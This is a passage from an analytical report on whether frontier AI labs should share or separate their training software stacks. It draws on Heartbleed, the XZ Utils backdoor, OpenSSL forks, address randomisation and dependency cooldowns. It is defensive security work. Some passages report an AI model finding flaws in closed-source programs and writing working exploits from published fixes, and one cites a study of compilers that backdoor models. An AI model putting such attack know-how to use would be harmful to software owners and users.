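### Heartbleed: a flaw that few people looked for

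OpenSSL is an open-source library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. In 2011 a graduate student who volunteered for the project made a mistake in an update, and the consultant who approved the update missed it. The code didn't check a length that the other computer supplied, so anyone on the internet could read parts of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. The flaw, later named Heartbleed, was in the version OpenSSL released in March 2012.

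As far as is known, nobody noticed the Heartbleed bug for about two years. Schneier (2014) pointed out in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free, yet none took the time to review the code after its release. Having many users did not help expose the bug because the software worked normally for anyone who used it as intended. In the model above, *p* was close to zero for every user.

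Neel Mehta of Google's security team found the Heartbleed flaw around 21 March 2014 and reported it on 1 April. Mehta said he found it through a "laborious" review of the source code, according to Kogonuso's *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014). The Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently on 3 April, as Finland's national cyber security centre confirmed in a message archived by Openwall (2014).

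Openness helped Mehta, who could read code that his employer did not own. It was probably not essential to finding the flaw, since Codenomicon, which also found it, made tools that test software from the outside. Both discoveries came from security specialists, and the short gap between them suggests that qualified people could find the flaw once they looked. "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking," said Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, in a remark quoted by Alexopoulos and colleagues.

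Heartbleed also shows the risk of sharing software. Li, Weaver and colleagues estimated that it had exposed between 24 and 55 percent of popular encrypted websites. But the same fix worked for all of them. SecurityWeek reported that all but five of the 100 most popular sites were safe within a day of the announcement, and all of the top 500 within two days. Progress then stalled, and almost two months later 3 percent of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable.

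Frontier labs are more like the top 500 than the stragglers, so they could probably install an urgent fix within days if they were willing to interrupt a training run. But a fix cannot recover anything an intruder took in the two years before it, such as encryption keys or model weights.

Within weeks of the crisis, the Linux Foundation set up a fund to support OpenSSL and similar projects, with contributions from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others. Meanwhile, some developers began maintaining their own versions. Companies that had relied on OpenSSL for years could have shared the cost of checking it much earlier, but they began to do so on this scale only after it had failed them all at once.

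### XZ Utils: a backdoor that slowed a login

Heartbleed was an accident, but the XZ Utils attacker deliberately exploited the project's openness. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, and in 2021 it depended on one unpaid maintainer. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful changes. Other accounts complained about the slow pace and pressed the maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan gradually won enough trust to publish releases.

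On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor. On certain Linux systems, it would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running speed tests when he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and announced the backdoor on a public mailing list on 29 March, 34 days after the release.

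This is close to what Raymond described. Freund was a user who exercised the software in an unusual way, and he wrote that he was not a security researcher. Because the code was open, he could trace the problem through several other projects' software, and specialists around the world could join in as soon as he announced it. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux, but not their stable releases.

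The detection also depended on luck, since a faster backdoor would have given Freund nothing to notice. Reading the public repository would not have revealed the whole attack, because Jia Tan had disguised the harmful code there as test data and put a script needed to activate it only in the packaged release. Few people compare a package with its repository line by line. A company's private library would not have accepted a stranger as a maintainer, but it would also have had no outsider like Freund to notice the delay.

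Labs that run only older, stable versions benefit from people like Freund who install new ones early. A lab that waited a week before installing any new package version would have avoided the malicious Lightning and LiteLLM releases, which outsiders caught within hours. A week would have been too short for XZ Utils, because nobody raised the alarm until almost five weeks after the malicious release.

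## The case for separate or in-house stacks

The simplest argument for a separate stack is that a malicious release of PyTorch can't harm a lab that never installs PyTorch, however long outsiders take to notice it. How much a lab gains depends on how far it separates, because some stacks that look independent still contain most of the shared code.

### Four ways to separate

A lab can keep a private fork of PyTorch, switch to a different public framework such as JAX, or write a framework in-house. It can also maintain two stacks and use both. These options change a PyTorch user's exposure in different ways:

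| Kind of failure | Private fork | Different public framework | In-house framework | Two stacks in one lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious release | Stays out unless engineers merge it | The new project could publish one | Only an intruder in the lab's own systems could make one | Either project could publish one |
| Exploitable flaw | Old flaws remain; later ones arrive with merged code | The new project's flaws replace PyTorch's | The lab's own flaws replace PyTorch's | The lab has both sets |
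| Silent numerical error | Old errors remain; later ones arrive with merged code | The new project's errors replace PyTorch's | The lab's own errors replace PyTorch's | The lab has both sets, but comparing results can reveal them |
| Faulty update | Engineers choose what to merge | The new project's updates can fail | The lab's own updates can fail | Work can move to the other stack |

The table covers only the framework. Flaws in NCCL, the drivers or a helper package such as Lightning remain wherever the lab still uses them.

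A private fork of PyTorch inherits every flaw PyTorch had when it was copied. For as long as the fork exists, engineers must adapt each upstream fix to code that has drifted from the original. If they stop, the fork keeps flaws that were later fixed in PyTorch.

A lab that moves to JAX still benefits from outside testers, but it has to rewrite its training code and retrain its engineers. It also shares its exposure with the labs that already use JAX. An in-house framework separates a lab more fully, but its code is new and nobody outside has tested it. Microsoft's YOLO is somewhere between a fork and an in-house framework, because it replaces much of PyTorch but still runs on top of it.

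Two stacks in one lab give an intruder more ways in, as Schneier warned, but they also allow differential testing, in which the lab runs the same computation on both and investigates any disagreement. The other three options don't provide this check on silent numerical errors unless the lab keeps another implementation for comparison.

### What a lab gains and gives up

Separate stacks force an attacker to start again at each lab. If the code is also private, the attacker has to get hold of it before looking for flaws.

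A private stack can also be smaller, which leaves engineers fewer features to patch. PyTorch has to support many kinds of chip and keep other people's old programs working, whereas a lab may train on only two or three kinds of chip and can update all its own programs together. The lab could also refuse model files in pickle, an old Python format whose files can run code when opened, and accept only formats that hold plain data.

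A lab that owns its framework decides what goes into each release and when it ships. It can fix a bug the day it finds one, without persuading upstream maintainers that the bug matters. Users of a public framework can patch their own copies too, but they must then maintain a small fork.

A lab that keeps its training code private gives up a great deal of free help in finding flaws. In January 2026 OpenSSL announced a memory flaw in its handling of one type of key file. According to the advisory archived by Openwall, a researcher at Aisle Research had reported it in September 2025, and someone at Metadust reported it independently a month later. Neither could have reported the flaw without access to the code.

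A private stack also depends on fewer people. If three engineers understand the compiler and two of them leave, the lab may struggle to tell a compiler bug from a problem with the model. Their replacements will be new to the code and so more likely to introduce vulnerabilities, as Meneely found with Apache. Fewer colleagues would also know the code well enough to catch a dishonest engineer.

Carrying over a fix from upstream involves work beyond changing the code. In a mailing-list discussion titled *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, one participant objected when OpenSSL published a low-severity fix without a new release. The participant warned that security scanners would flag every product that contained the old version, taking up "thousands of engineering hours", and that each distributor that copied the fix would have to write its own notice about it.

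### What OpenSSL's forks inherited

OpenSSL's forks provide a long record of what happens to forked code. In 2014, after Heartbleed, OpenBSD's developers copied OpenSSL to create LibreSSL, and Google created BoringSSL for its own products. Both teams deleted a lot of code. Because both forks are public, their record shows the effects of forking but not the effects of keeping code secret.

| OpenSSL's announcement | BoringSSL | LibreSSL |
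|---|---|---|
| March 2022: one flaw | Had the faulty code, mostly out of attackers' reach | Affected |
| February 2023: eight flaws | Affected by one | Affected by at least one |
| January 2026: twelve flaws | Affected by none | Apparently affected by three |
| April 2026: seven flaws | Affected by none | Apparently affected by two |

BoringSSL (2026) reviewed 19 flaws in OpenSSL, twelve in January and seven in April. OpenSSL's developers had introduced 12 of the 19 after Google forked the code to create BoringSSL. The other seven were in code that BoringSSL had deleted, in six cases at the time of the fork.

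LibreSSL kept more of the original features. The 2026 release notes for LibreSSL 4.3.2 do not give catalogue numbers, but five of the fixes match descriptions of the January and April flaws. OpenSSL had rated all five as low severity, and BoringSSL had removed the affected code for each. BoringSSL dates one of these flaws, in timestamp handling, to after the fork, so LibreSSL's developers probably imported it later with a new feature. This can happen to any fork that keeps taking code from upstream.

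The 2022 flaw shows how removing a feature can make a bug harmless. A routine for calculating square roots could run forever if given a number that was not prime, and a malicious certificate could supply such a number by defining its own mathematical curve. BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2022) explains that the fork had the same faulty routine but accepted only well-known curves, so certificates could not trigger the fault. LibreSSL was vulnerable, and two Google employees reported the flaw and supplied the fix.

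Forking offered less protection against old flaws in features that all the libraries kept. All three had the one high-severity flaw in the February 2023 group, which could let an attacker read a program's memory through malicious certificate data. BoringSSL's engineers found it while revising their copy of the code and told OpenSSL, according to BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2023). LibreSSL also released a fix. Maintaining a fork had given a second team a reason to read the code closely.

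BoringSSL's users sometimes got protection much earlier than OpenSSL's. BoringSSL's engineers fixed the cause of one timing leak in 2018 and explained the fix to OpenSSL, which announced the flaw only in February 2023. According to BoringSSL's records, they also fixed an error in certificate checking in December 2022, three months before OpenSSL announced it. Fixes have also gone the other way, with LibreSSL receiving one for a memory error through OpenSSL in September 2025.

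A private fork could take fixes from upstream in the same way, and its engineers could report what they found. But nobody from a sister project could read its code and point out a mistake. Its engineers would also have to check every upstream announcement against their own version, even if it turned out to be unaffected. After the January flaws, for example, BoringSSL's team audited every use of a data structure it still shared with OpenSSL and found nothing wrong. There would be many such checks, since OpenSSL patched about a dozen more flaws in September (Kovacs, *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL*, 2026) and another 16 on 1 December (Linuxiac, *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

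OpenSSL's announcements also do not cover flaws that the forks introduced, so counting only the flaws they escaped overstates the benefit. LibreSSL 4.3.2 corrected an error in its own certificate checker that could overwrite a few bytes of memory. In November, LibreSSL 4.4.1 fixed a flaw that let a program read outside its memory. The notes for version 4.3.5, released the same day, do not list that fix (Hansteen (2026), in *LibreSSL 4.3.5 and 4.4.1 released*), which suggests that a recent change introduced the problem.

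For labs, the comparison favours a fork that removes a lot of code over one that merely stops taking updates. A plain copy keeps the old flaws that every lab has in its pinned version. A fork protects better against flaws that upstream developers add later, and its engineers can also escape old flaws by deleting the features that contain them.

### Anderson on open and closed systems

Unlike BoringSSL, most of the labs' private code would be secret. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, asked in 2002 whether secrecy helps. He argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, and again in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, that under idealised conditions it makes no difference in the long run.

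Suppose testers run *t* random tests on a large program and remove every bug they find. A given bug *i* has a chance of e^(−*Eᵢt*) of surviving, where *Eᵢ* measures how readily a test triggers it. Anderson added up the bugs that remain and showed that the chance of a security failure on the next test is about

*K*/*t*

where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. Twice as much testing halves the failure rate.

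Hiding the source code makes each bug harder to find, by a factor Anderson called λ. This divides an attacker's rate of success by λ. But if the defenders also had to test without the source, their *t* tests were worth only *t*/λ, which leaves λ times as much for an attacker to find. The two effects cancel:

(1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*

For example, suppose λ is 5 and testers spend 10,000 hours without the source, which is equivalent to 2,000 hours with it. An attacker with the source would then need about 2,000 hours to find a flaw. An attacker without it would need five times as long, or about 10,000 hours, the same time the testers spent.

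A lab with an in-house stack is better placed than this, because its engineers can read the source and attackers can't. An attacker's rate of success is then *K*/(λ*t*), compared with *K*/*T* for a public framework that people have spent *T* hours testing. If the code is equally good, the private stack is therefore safer when λ*t* is greater than *T*. Anderson cited an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems, so the lab would have to do between a fifth and a third as much testing as all the public framework's testers combined. That is a lot for one company, although a stack with fewer features needs less testing.

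The formula assumes that bugs are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that developers fix each one immediately. Anderson was mainly interested in how reality departs from these assumptions. He cited a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. A lab that owned its code could be much quicker. But he also thought that hostile testers find more bugs than testers paid by the vendor, and a private stack would have few hostile testers apart from real attackers.

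Obscurity can also leave related weaknesses in place for a long time. Banks protected cash-machine PINs with special processors that few outsiders had studied in about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its value.

Rare bugs favour the attacker in any system. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug and can expect to find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours testing has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding the bug the attacker found. This is a reason to delete code, which removes bugs without anyone having to find them.

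Secrecy does not protect against silent numerical errors or faulty updates, because they occur without an attacker. For these faults, hiding the code would only deprive the lab of outside testers. Anderson's argument therefore gives a lab more reason to hide its network code and file readers than its matrix-multiplication kernels.

### Secrecy when AI can read machine code

AI models have made it easier to find flaws in software without its source code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model examined closed-source programs. The model reconstructed plausible source code from the machine code, then searched both for flaws. It found some in browsers and operating systems, including flaws that could let an attacker shut down a server remotely or take full control of a smartphone. The researchers withheld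 the details because the companies had not yet fixed the flaws.

The older estimate of λ is therefore probably too high for an attacker who has the compiled program and a capable model. Anyone can download NVIDIA's compiled cuBLAS and cuDNN, so keeping their source code secret protects them less than it used to. But a lab doesn't distribute its in-house framework in any form, so an attacker has to steal the code before an AI model can search it.

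Theft of source code is quite possible, though. In the TanStack incident, malware reached source-code repositories that two OpenAI employees could access. Searching stolen code for flaws is cheap by a lab's standards. Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000. The model found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw, despite OpenBSD's reputation for security.

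Labs can run the same search on their own stacks before an attacker has seen them. AI therefore makes secrecy less valuable, but it also partly replaces the outside reviewers that a private stack loses. In Anderson's terms, λ falls and the lab's own testing, *t*, rises.

Public fixes also put private forks at risk, because they show attackers where the flaws were. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws that developers had already fixed. The model picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. A fork that is months behind on fixes is exposed to this kind of attack even if nobody outside the lab has seen its code, because attackers can guess that it still has the old upstream flaw.

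### Several platforms in one company

Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. In August and early September 2025, some users noticed that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to three separate bugs. The bugs affected models that were answering users, not models in training, but training uses similar compilers and libraries.

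InfoQ (2025) summarised the three faults. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. A wrong setting on the TPU servers corrupted some output from three models between 25 August and 2 September. The third fault was a dormant bug in XLA, the compiler for TPUs. Anthropic triggered it by changing the code that helps choose each word of an answer, and it degraded Claude Haiku 3.5's answers for more than a week.

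The separate platforms limited the damage, because a bug in the TPU compiler could not affect answers from GPUs. But they also made the bugs harder to diagnose. According to a passage quoted by InfoQ, each bug produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates", so users' complaints did not point to one cause. Willison (2025), a software developer, had not realised how much complexity the mixture of platforms added. Anthropic has to optimise its software separately for each platform.

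Having three platforms did not automatically give Anthropic a working differential test. Claude's output is partly random, so two healthy servers can answer the same question differently. A useful test has to compare the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, and engineers must decide how large a difference counts as a fault. A lab that trained on two stacks would have to make the same decision, because rounding can differ between stacks even when both work correctly.

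Anthropic worked with XLA's developers to fix the bug in the compiler, and the fix could also help other companies that use TPUs. If Anthropic had written its own compiler, it would have avoided this bug but would have had to fix that compiler's bugs without outside help.

### How far AI coding lowers the price

Writing a training framework used to take a large team several years. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that AI coding agents at NVIDIA produced in about two months. People set the goals and priorities but did not review individual changes. The agents wrote the code, ran the tests and kept the changes that passed.

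VibeTensor has its own dispatcher, memory manager and system for calculating gradients. Its core contains about 63,500 lines of code, and the agents wrote another 54,000 lines of tests. It trained three small models, including a miniature language model, with learning curves similar to PyTorch's.

It was also between 1.7 and 6.2 times slower than PyTorch on those three tasks. One reason was a lock that let only one backward calculation run at a time to prevent errors, which left the GPU waiting. Many operations were missing, and support for several GPUs was experimental. Four GPUs processed about 1.7 times as much data as one.

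Slow software can cost a frontier lab more than the engineers who would have made it faster. If a training run uses $100 million of computing, a 10 percent slowdown adds $10 million. Xu and colleagues presented VibeTensor as a research prototype and warned against using it in production. Coding agents have improved a good deal since January 2026, and a lab could tune a framework for its own chips, so the slowdown would probably be smaller today.

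The work of checking the code may be harder to reduce. In one case, training went wrong only after many steps, because the program reused GPU memory without clearing it. The agents then added tests that ran for many steps, but such tests catch only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of. A frontier training run lasts far longer and uses far more chips than any test could, so some errors may first appear in the real run.

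VibeTensor was not fully independent of PyTorch either. The agents checked many results against PyTorch's, so they could have copied PyTorch's errors. The framework also runs on NVIDIA's CUDA software. AI models that learned from the same public code may also make some of the same mistakes.

AI agents may be more useful for maintaining a fork of PyTorch than for writing a new framework. They could adapt each upstream fix within hours and test it against the lab's own programs, which would shorten the period when attackers can exploit a flaw already fixed in PyTorch but not in the fork. The lab would still benefit from outsiders reporting flaws in PyTorch, but its fork would also retain any undiscovered flaws in the PyTorch code it kept.

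## The case for shared code with added diversity

A lab can also keep the shared framework but change its own copy just enough that an attack developed on another copy fails. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, recommended such a policy to the US Air Force. (Fred Schneider is not the Bruce Schneier of the Windows debate.) In 2007 the Air Force planned to run nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, which worried security experts. Its chief information officer's staff asked for a workshop, and 18 speakers from universities and industry took part on 30 October. Schneider (2008) reported the results in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. Birman and Schneider (2009) then argued publicly, in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, that a monoculture with automatically added diversity was a sensible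 defence.

### Attacks on configuration, technology and trust

Birman and Schneider sorted attacks by who introduced the weakness. A configuration attack exploits a mistake by an administrator or user. *Dangers of consolidation*, a set of Cornell lecture slides, gives the example of installing the mail program Sendmail with its back door enabled. A technology attack exploits an error by the software's developers, such as the missing length check behind Heartbleed. A trust attack exploits a network architect's assumption that one machine can safely trust another.

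A monoculture helps against configuration attacks because experts can prepare one setup carefully and lock it down. If every machine is different, somebody has probably set up at least one of them badly. For a lab, the equivalent is a single approved container image that its best security engineers have checked. The workshop participants believed configuration mistakes were the most common way for attackers to get in, but had no data. Birman and Schneider suggested that the National Security Agency could check whether this was true.

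Birman and Schneider then asked how attackers would react. A hostile government is unlikely to use a subtle attack while an obvious one still works, so fixing the configuration would push it towards flaws in the software itself. A monoculture is weakest against attacks on these flaws, since one flaw opens every machine. Birman and Schneider therefore wanted artificial diversity, meaning automatic changes that make copies of a program differ internally while behaving the same. They advised the Air Force to go ahead with its uniform desktops but to move quickly from Windows XP to Windows Vista, which randomised the operating system's layout in memory.

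Diversity makes trust attacks easier. Machines inside an organisation's network usually trust each other more than they trust outsiders, so an attacker who captures one can use it to reach the rest. If a network has three kinds of machine, each with an independent 10 percent chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one kind has such a flaw is about 27 percent. Schneier made a similar point about a company that runs two operating systems. Birman and Schneider proposed giving each machine only the permissions it needs, whether or not the machines are alike.

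The machines in a training cluster must exchange results at every step, so mixing frameworks inside one cluster would give attackers more ways in without limiting the damage much. This objection does not apply to two labs that choose different frameworks, because neither lab gives the other's machines trusted access.

### How address-space randomisation works

The standard example of artificial diversity is address-space randomisation. Every instruction in a running program has an address, a number that marks its place in memory. Some memory errors let an attacker change which address the program goes to next, and so choose which instructions it runs. To do this, the attacker has to know where those instructions are. If every copy of the program loads at the same place, the attacker can work out the addresses for all of them from one copy.

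*Oreo* (2024), a paper on protecting address space layout randomization from attacks that exploit the processor's design, describes how the technique works. The operating system sets aside a range of addresses much larger than the program needs. It then picks a secret random distance, called an offset, and places the program's code that far into the range.

Suppose the range begins at address 1,000,000 and the instructions an attacker wants are 5,000 places into the code. Without randomisation, they are always at 1,005,000, but a random offset of 320,000 moves them to 1,325,000. An attack that still uses 1,005,000 misses them, and the program usually crashes.

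The protection depends on how many offsets are possible. With *b* random bits there are 2ᵇ offsets, so a single guess succeeds with probability 1/2ᵇ. Older 32-bit versions of Linux used as few as 8 bits for some regions, or 256 positions. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues demonstrated an attack that defeated the defence on 32-bit systems because there were so few bits to guess. On 64-bit machines, which labs use, Linux has used 28 bits for the same regions, or about 268 million positions, which makes guessing impractical.

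But an attacker may not have to guess the offset. All the code in a block moves together, so a second flaw that reveals one address also reveals the offset. In the example, anyone who learns that the instructions are at 1,325,000 can subtract 1,005,000 and then locate everything else. *N-Variant Systems* describes a design that runs several variants of a program side by side on the same input. An attack built for one variant makes another behave differently, so the system can detect the attack without relying on a secret. Running the extra copies requires more computing.

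With randomisation, an attempted break-in typically crashes the program instead of succeeding. Birman and Schneider considered this a serious limitation for the Air Force, which cannot have its command systems go down in combat. A lab would usually prefer a crash to a break-in, because stolen model weights cannot be taken back. If it saves the state of a training run every half hour, a crash loses about 15 minutes of work on average, plus the time to restart. An attacker who can cause crashes repeatedly could still stop training.

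### What randomisation can do for a training framework

Randomisation is useful for the C++ parts of PyTorch and JAX, where memory errors occur. An attacker who exploited a mismatch like the one Yang and colleagues found between PyTorch's Python interface and its C++ code would still have to find out where things were in memory. Linux gives labs this protection with almost no overhead, so they hardly have to choose it, and their copies of the same code already differ slightly in memory layout.

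Automated diversity, such as randomising memory addresses, does much less for Python. Birman and Schneider noted in 2007 that it did not cover interpreted languages. A Python script refers to functions by name, and the interpreter finds them wherever they are in memory, so a hostile script runs as well on a randomised machine as on any other. Birman and Schneider also warned that a widely used standard is itself a monoculture, because attackers can exploit what the standard allows instead of an error in someone's code. The pickle format, which is used for model files, is an example. It allows a file to run code, and changing memory addresses does not prevent this.

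GPU kernels need separate protection because they run on a different chip with its own memory. Randomising the main processor's memory layout would not stop a kernel from writing outside its array. *GPUArmor* (2025) proposes hardware and software changes to prevent memory errors on GPUs.

An attacker who plants code in a release does not need to know any memory addresses, because the code arrives as part of the program and the operating system opens files and network connections for it as it would for any other code. Randomisation does not help with a wrong formula either. If a kernel divides by *n* where it should divide by *n* − 1, every copy will have the same error, because artificial diversity is designed to leave a program's results unchanged. Labs need other kinds of diversity to protect against these two failures.

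### Waiting before installing a new version

The easiest way to differ from other users is to upgrade later than they do. William Woodruff found that eight of ten attacks on software packages had less than a week in which to do harm, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). A seven-day wait would have stopped most of them. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026 with a similar result. GitHub hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its updating tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default before it proposes a new version. Both samples include only detected attacks, so they probably overstate how much a short wait achieves.

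Few projects delayed dependency updates before GitHub made a delay the default. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found 135 adopters among 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64.3 percent set it to seven days. Projects may have chosen seven days more from convention than from evidence, because a popular checking tool warns about any shorter delay, and such warnings prompted many of the adoptions.

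A wait also delays fixes. Consider a lab whose build system fetches the newest version of a package every hour. If an attacker publishes a malicious version and the index withdraws it an hour later, the lab will almost certainly install it. With a seven-day wait, it never will. But suppose that upstream publishes a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using. The seven-day rule now leaves the lab exposed for another week. If an attack has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each of those days, the wait adds a risk of 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8 percent. For comparison, a lab that installs 100 updates a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious, has about a 1 percent chance per year of installing a bad one. With these invented numbers, delaying a single urgent fix does more harm than a year of waiting prevents. Exempting urgent fixes avoids most of that harm:

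| Event | No wait | Seven-day wait | Seven-day wait, urgent fixes exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious release, withdrawn after an hour | Lab may install it | Avoided | Avoided, unless it passes as an urgent fix |
| Malicious release, discovered after five weeks | Lab may install it | Lab may install it after a week | Lab may install it after a week |
| Fix for a flaw already under attack | Available at once | Seven more days of exposure | Available at once |
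| Security fix that nobody has labelled as one | Available at once | Seven more days of exposure | Seven more days of exposure |

*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) estimates how much delaying updates increases the risk of compromise. It draws on 350 campaigns between 2008 and 2020 by sophisticated attackers, many of them linked to governments, and compares ways of updating five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player. In its most favourable scenario, an organisation that always updated immediately had a 22.2 percent chance of being compromised if attacked. A one-month delay raised the chance to 58.3 percent, making the odds 4.9 times as high.

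These figures do not transfer directly to PyTorch, because it is not a desktop program that opens documents from strangers. The study also dated events only to the month, so it could not measure the effect of a week. Its other main result is more useful to labs. An organisation that needed a month to test updates did almost as well if it installed only those that fixed published flaws. Its chance of compromise was 61.1 percent, and it installed 44 updates instead of 357. This supports treating security fixes differently from other updates.

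Dependabot already lets security updates skip the wait, and PyPI recommends combining any wait with a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities. Attackers could exploit the exemption for security updates. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025), a critique of such waits, points out that an attacker could register a vulnerability in an older version to make people rush to a malicious new one. Someone at the lab should therefore read an urgent change before approving it. Cargo, the package manager for the Rust language, is testing a narrow exception in which an engineer names one exact version and the tool records that choice.

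OpenAI's delay settings had not reached the two devices that the TanStack malware infected. If a lab enforces the delay on its internal mirror, it covers every machine that installs from there. The mirror can also count the delay from when it first received a file. Dependabot has sometimes counted from the date of the underlying code change, so a version prepared 100 days ago but released yesterday could pass a seven-day test.

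Critics also object that waiting depends on other people being harmed first. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* describes those who install immediately as unpaid testers for everyone else. A participant in the forum discussion *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* replied that security companies find the attacks, because successful detections are good marketing. Both accounts have some support. A security firm flagged the malicious PyTorch Lightning versions within minutes, but in the March attack on LiteLLM, PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 79 minutes after the upload. If everyone waited, scanners would still work, but user reports would stop. Attackers could also keep their code dormant for longer than the usual wait, and GitHub acknowledges that its delay does little against dormant backdoors.

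For frontier labs, the free-rider problem is more serious with faulty updates than with malware. A scanner can detect code that steals passwords, but not whether a new version slows down or miscalculates on 10,000 GPUs. Only a few organisations run the software at that scale, and if each waits for another to go first, faults that appear only at that scale will go undetected. The labs could take turns and share what they find. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed a similar arrangement in *Application Communities*, in which separate copies of one program watch for flaws and attacks and warn each other. Their scheme benefits from the monoculture, because a warning about one copy is most helpful to people who run the same code.

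### Rebuilding from source and removing unused parts

A lab can download PyTorch's source code and build the package itself. This protects against an attacker who can upload a package but cannot change the project's code. The two malicious Lightning versions did not match any release in the project's repository, according to Hopper, so a lab that built only from tagged releases would have avoided them.

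Linux distributions have long worked this way. *Package managers need to cool down* explains that a new version reaches Fedora's users only after review and a build on Fedora's own machines, whereas a package uploaded to PyPI is available worldwide within seconds. The XZ Utils backdoor still got through because the distributions built from the project's packaged release, which contained an activating script missing from the public repository. But rebuilding offers no protection when the attacker can change the repository too. According to Jensen and Wang, the intruder in the second LiteLLM attack, in October 2026, had gained control of the company's repositories and could have changed them.

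Building a large framework from source takes computing time and someone to maintain the process. Labs cannot build cuBLAS or cuDNN this way, because NVIDIA publishes only compiled files for them. An independent build keeps every accidental flaw in the source, so it mainly protects against malicious packages. A lab can also check the official build against its own, although harmless details such as timestamps may make the files differ.

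A lab that builds its own packages can also leave out what it does not use. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) describes a similar approach to 15 ready-made containers. The researchers removed the files each workload did not need, ran the smaller containers to confirm they still worked, and analysed the vulnerabilities the unnecessary files had introduced. Such a test can miss a file that the software needs only rarely, for instance to recover from a failure, so the lab should also test restarts and error handling.

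Removing parts of a framework makes each lab safer without making the labs very different. Two labs that train large language models need much the same operations, so both would keep the flaws in those operations. If each lab instead kept a random 40 percent of the framework, they would have only 16 percent of the original code in common.

### Checking selected computations on a second framework

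Differential testing can catch a wrong formula in code that every lab needs, which none of these measures does. A lab can use it without training on two frameworks. For example, a lab that trains in PyTorch could keep a second version, written in JAX, of a few important calculations, such as the loss, the attention operation and the optimiser's update. Engineers would give both versions the same inputs and weights and compare the results whenever they changed a kernel, a compiler or a framework version. Researchers use the same principle when they look for framework bugs with generated inputs.

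Errors can be hard to tell from rounding. In bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in training, a single rounding can shift a result by up to about 0.4 percent, compared with about 0.000006 percent in the 32-bit format. A faulty formula that makes every result 0.1 percent too large could therefore go unnoticed in bfloat16 but would be obvious in 32-bit arithmetic, so engineers should make the first comparison in high precision.

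Low-precision kernels are often separate code, so they need their own test. Rounding errors tend to fall on both sides of the true value, and the average of 10,000 independent errors is about 100 times smaller than a typical single error. Averaging does not shrink a constant excess of 0.1 percent, so the excess shows up in the result.

The second framework has to differ in the layers that perform the computation. Running the JAX version on a TPU or CPU keeps an error in cuBLAS from appearing in both results. Moving both versions to TPUs would make them share XLA instead.

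Some useful comparisons need only one framework. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) concerns compilers that change how a model behaves. That risk is a reason to compare the compiled model with the same model run one operation at a time.

Rerunning every training step on a second framework to compare results would roughly double the computing bill, but checking one step in a thousand on a $100 million run would cost about $100,000, plus the engineers' time. Sampling works well for catching a wrong formula, which affects every step that uses it, but it would miss most faults that occur only once.

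The machines that run the second framework need copies of the inputs and somewhere to report their results, but not credentials for the main cluster. Giving them any would create the extra entry point that Birman and Schneider warned about.

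## Which harms depend on all labs being hit at once

A second framework can help one lab catch its own errors, but five labs are not necessarily safer with five frameworks than with one. "Safer" could mean that fewer labs fail on average, that at least one lab failing is less likely, or that all five failing is less likely. Separate stacks can improve one of these while making another worse, so whether labs should use them depends on which harm is being considered.

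### One shared stack compared with five separate ones

Suppose *n* labs share a stack, and each year a flaw in it harms all of them with probability *p*. If each lab has its own stack instead, suppose each stack fails independently with probability *q* per year. Any given lab then escapes harm that year with probability 1 − *q*, and all *n* escape with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The numbers below are for five labs and use invented values of *p* and *q*.

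| Measure | Shared stack | *p* = 2% | Separate stacks | *q* = 2% | *q* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of labs that fail | *np* | 0.10 | *nq* | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chance that any lab fails | *p* | 2% | 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ | 9.6% | 22.6% |
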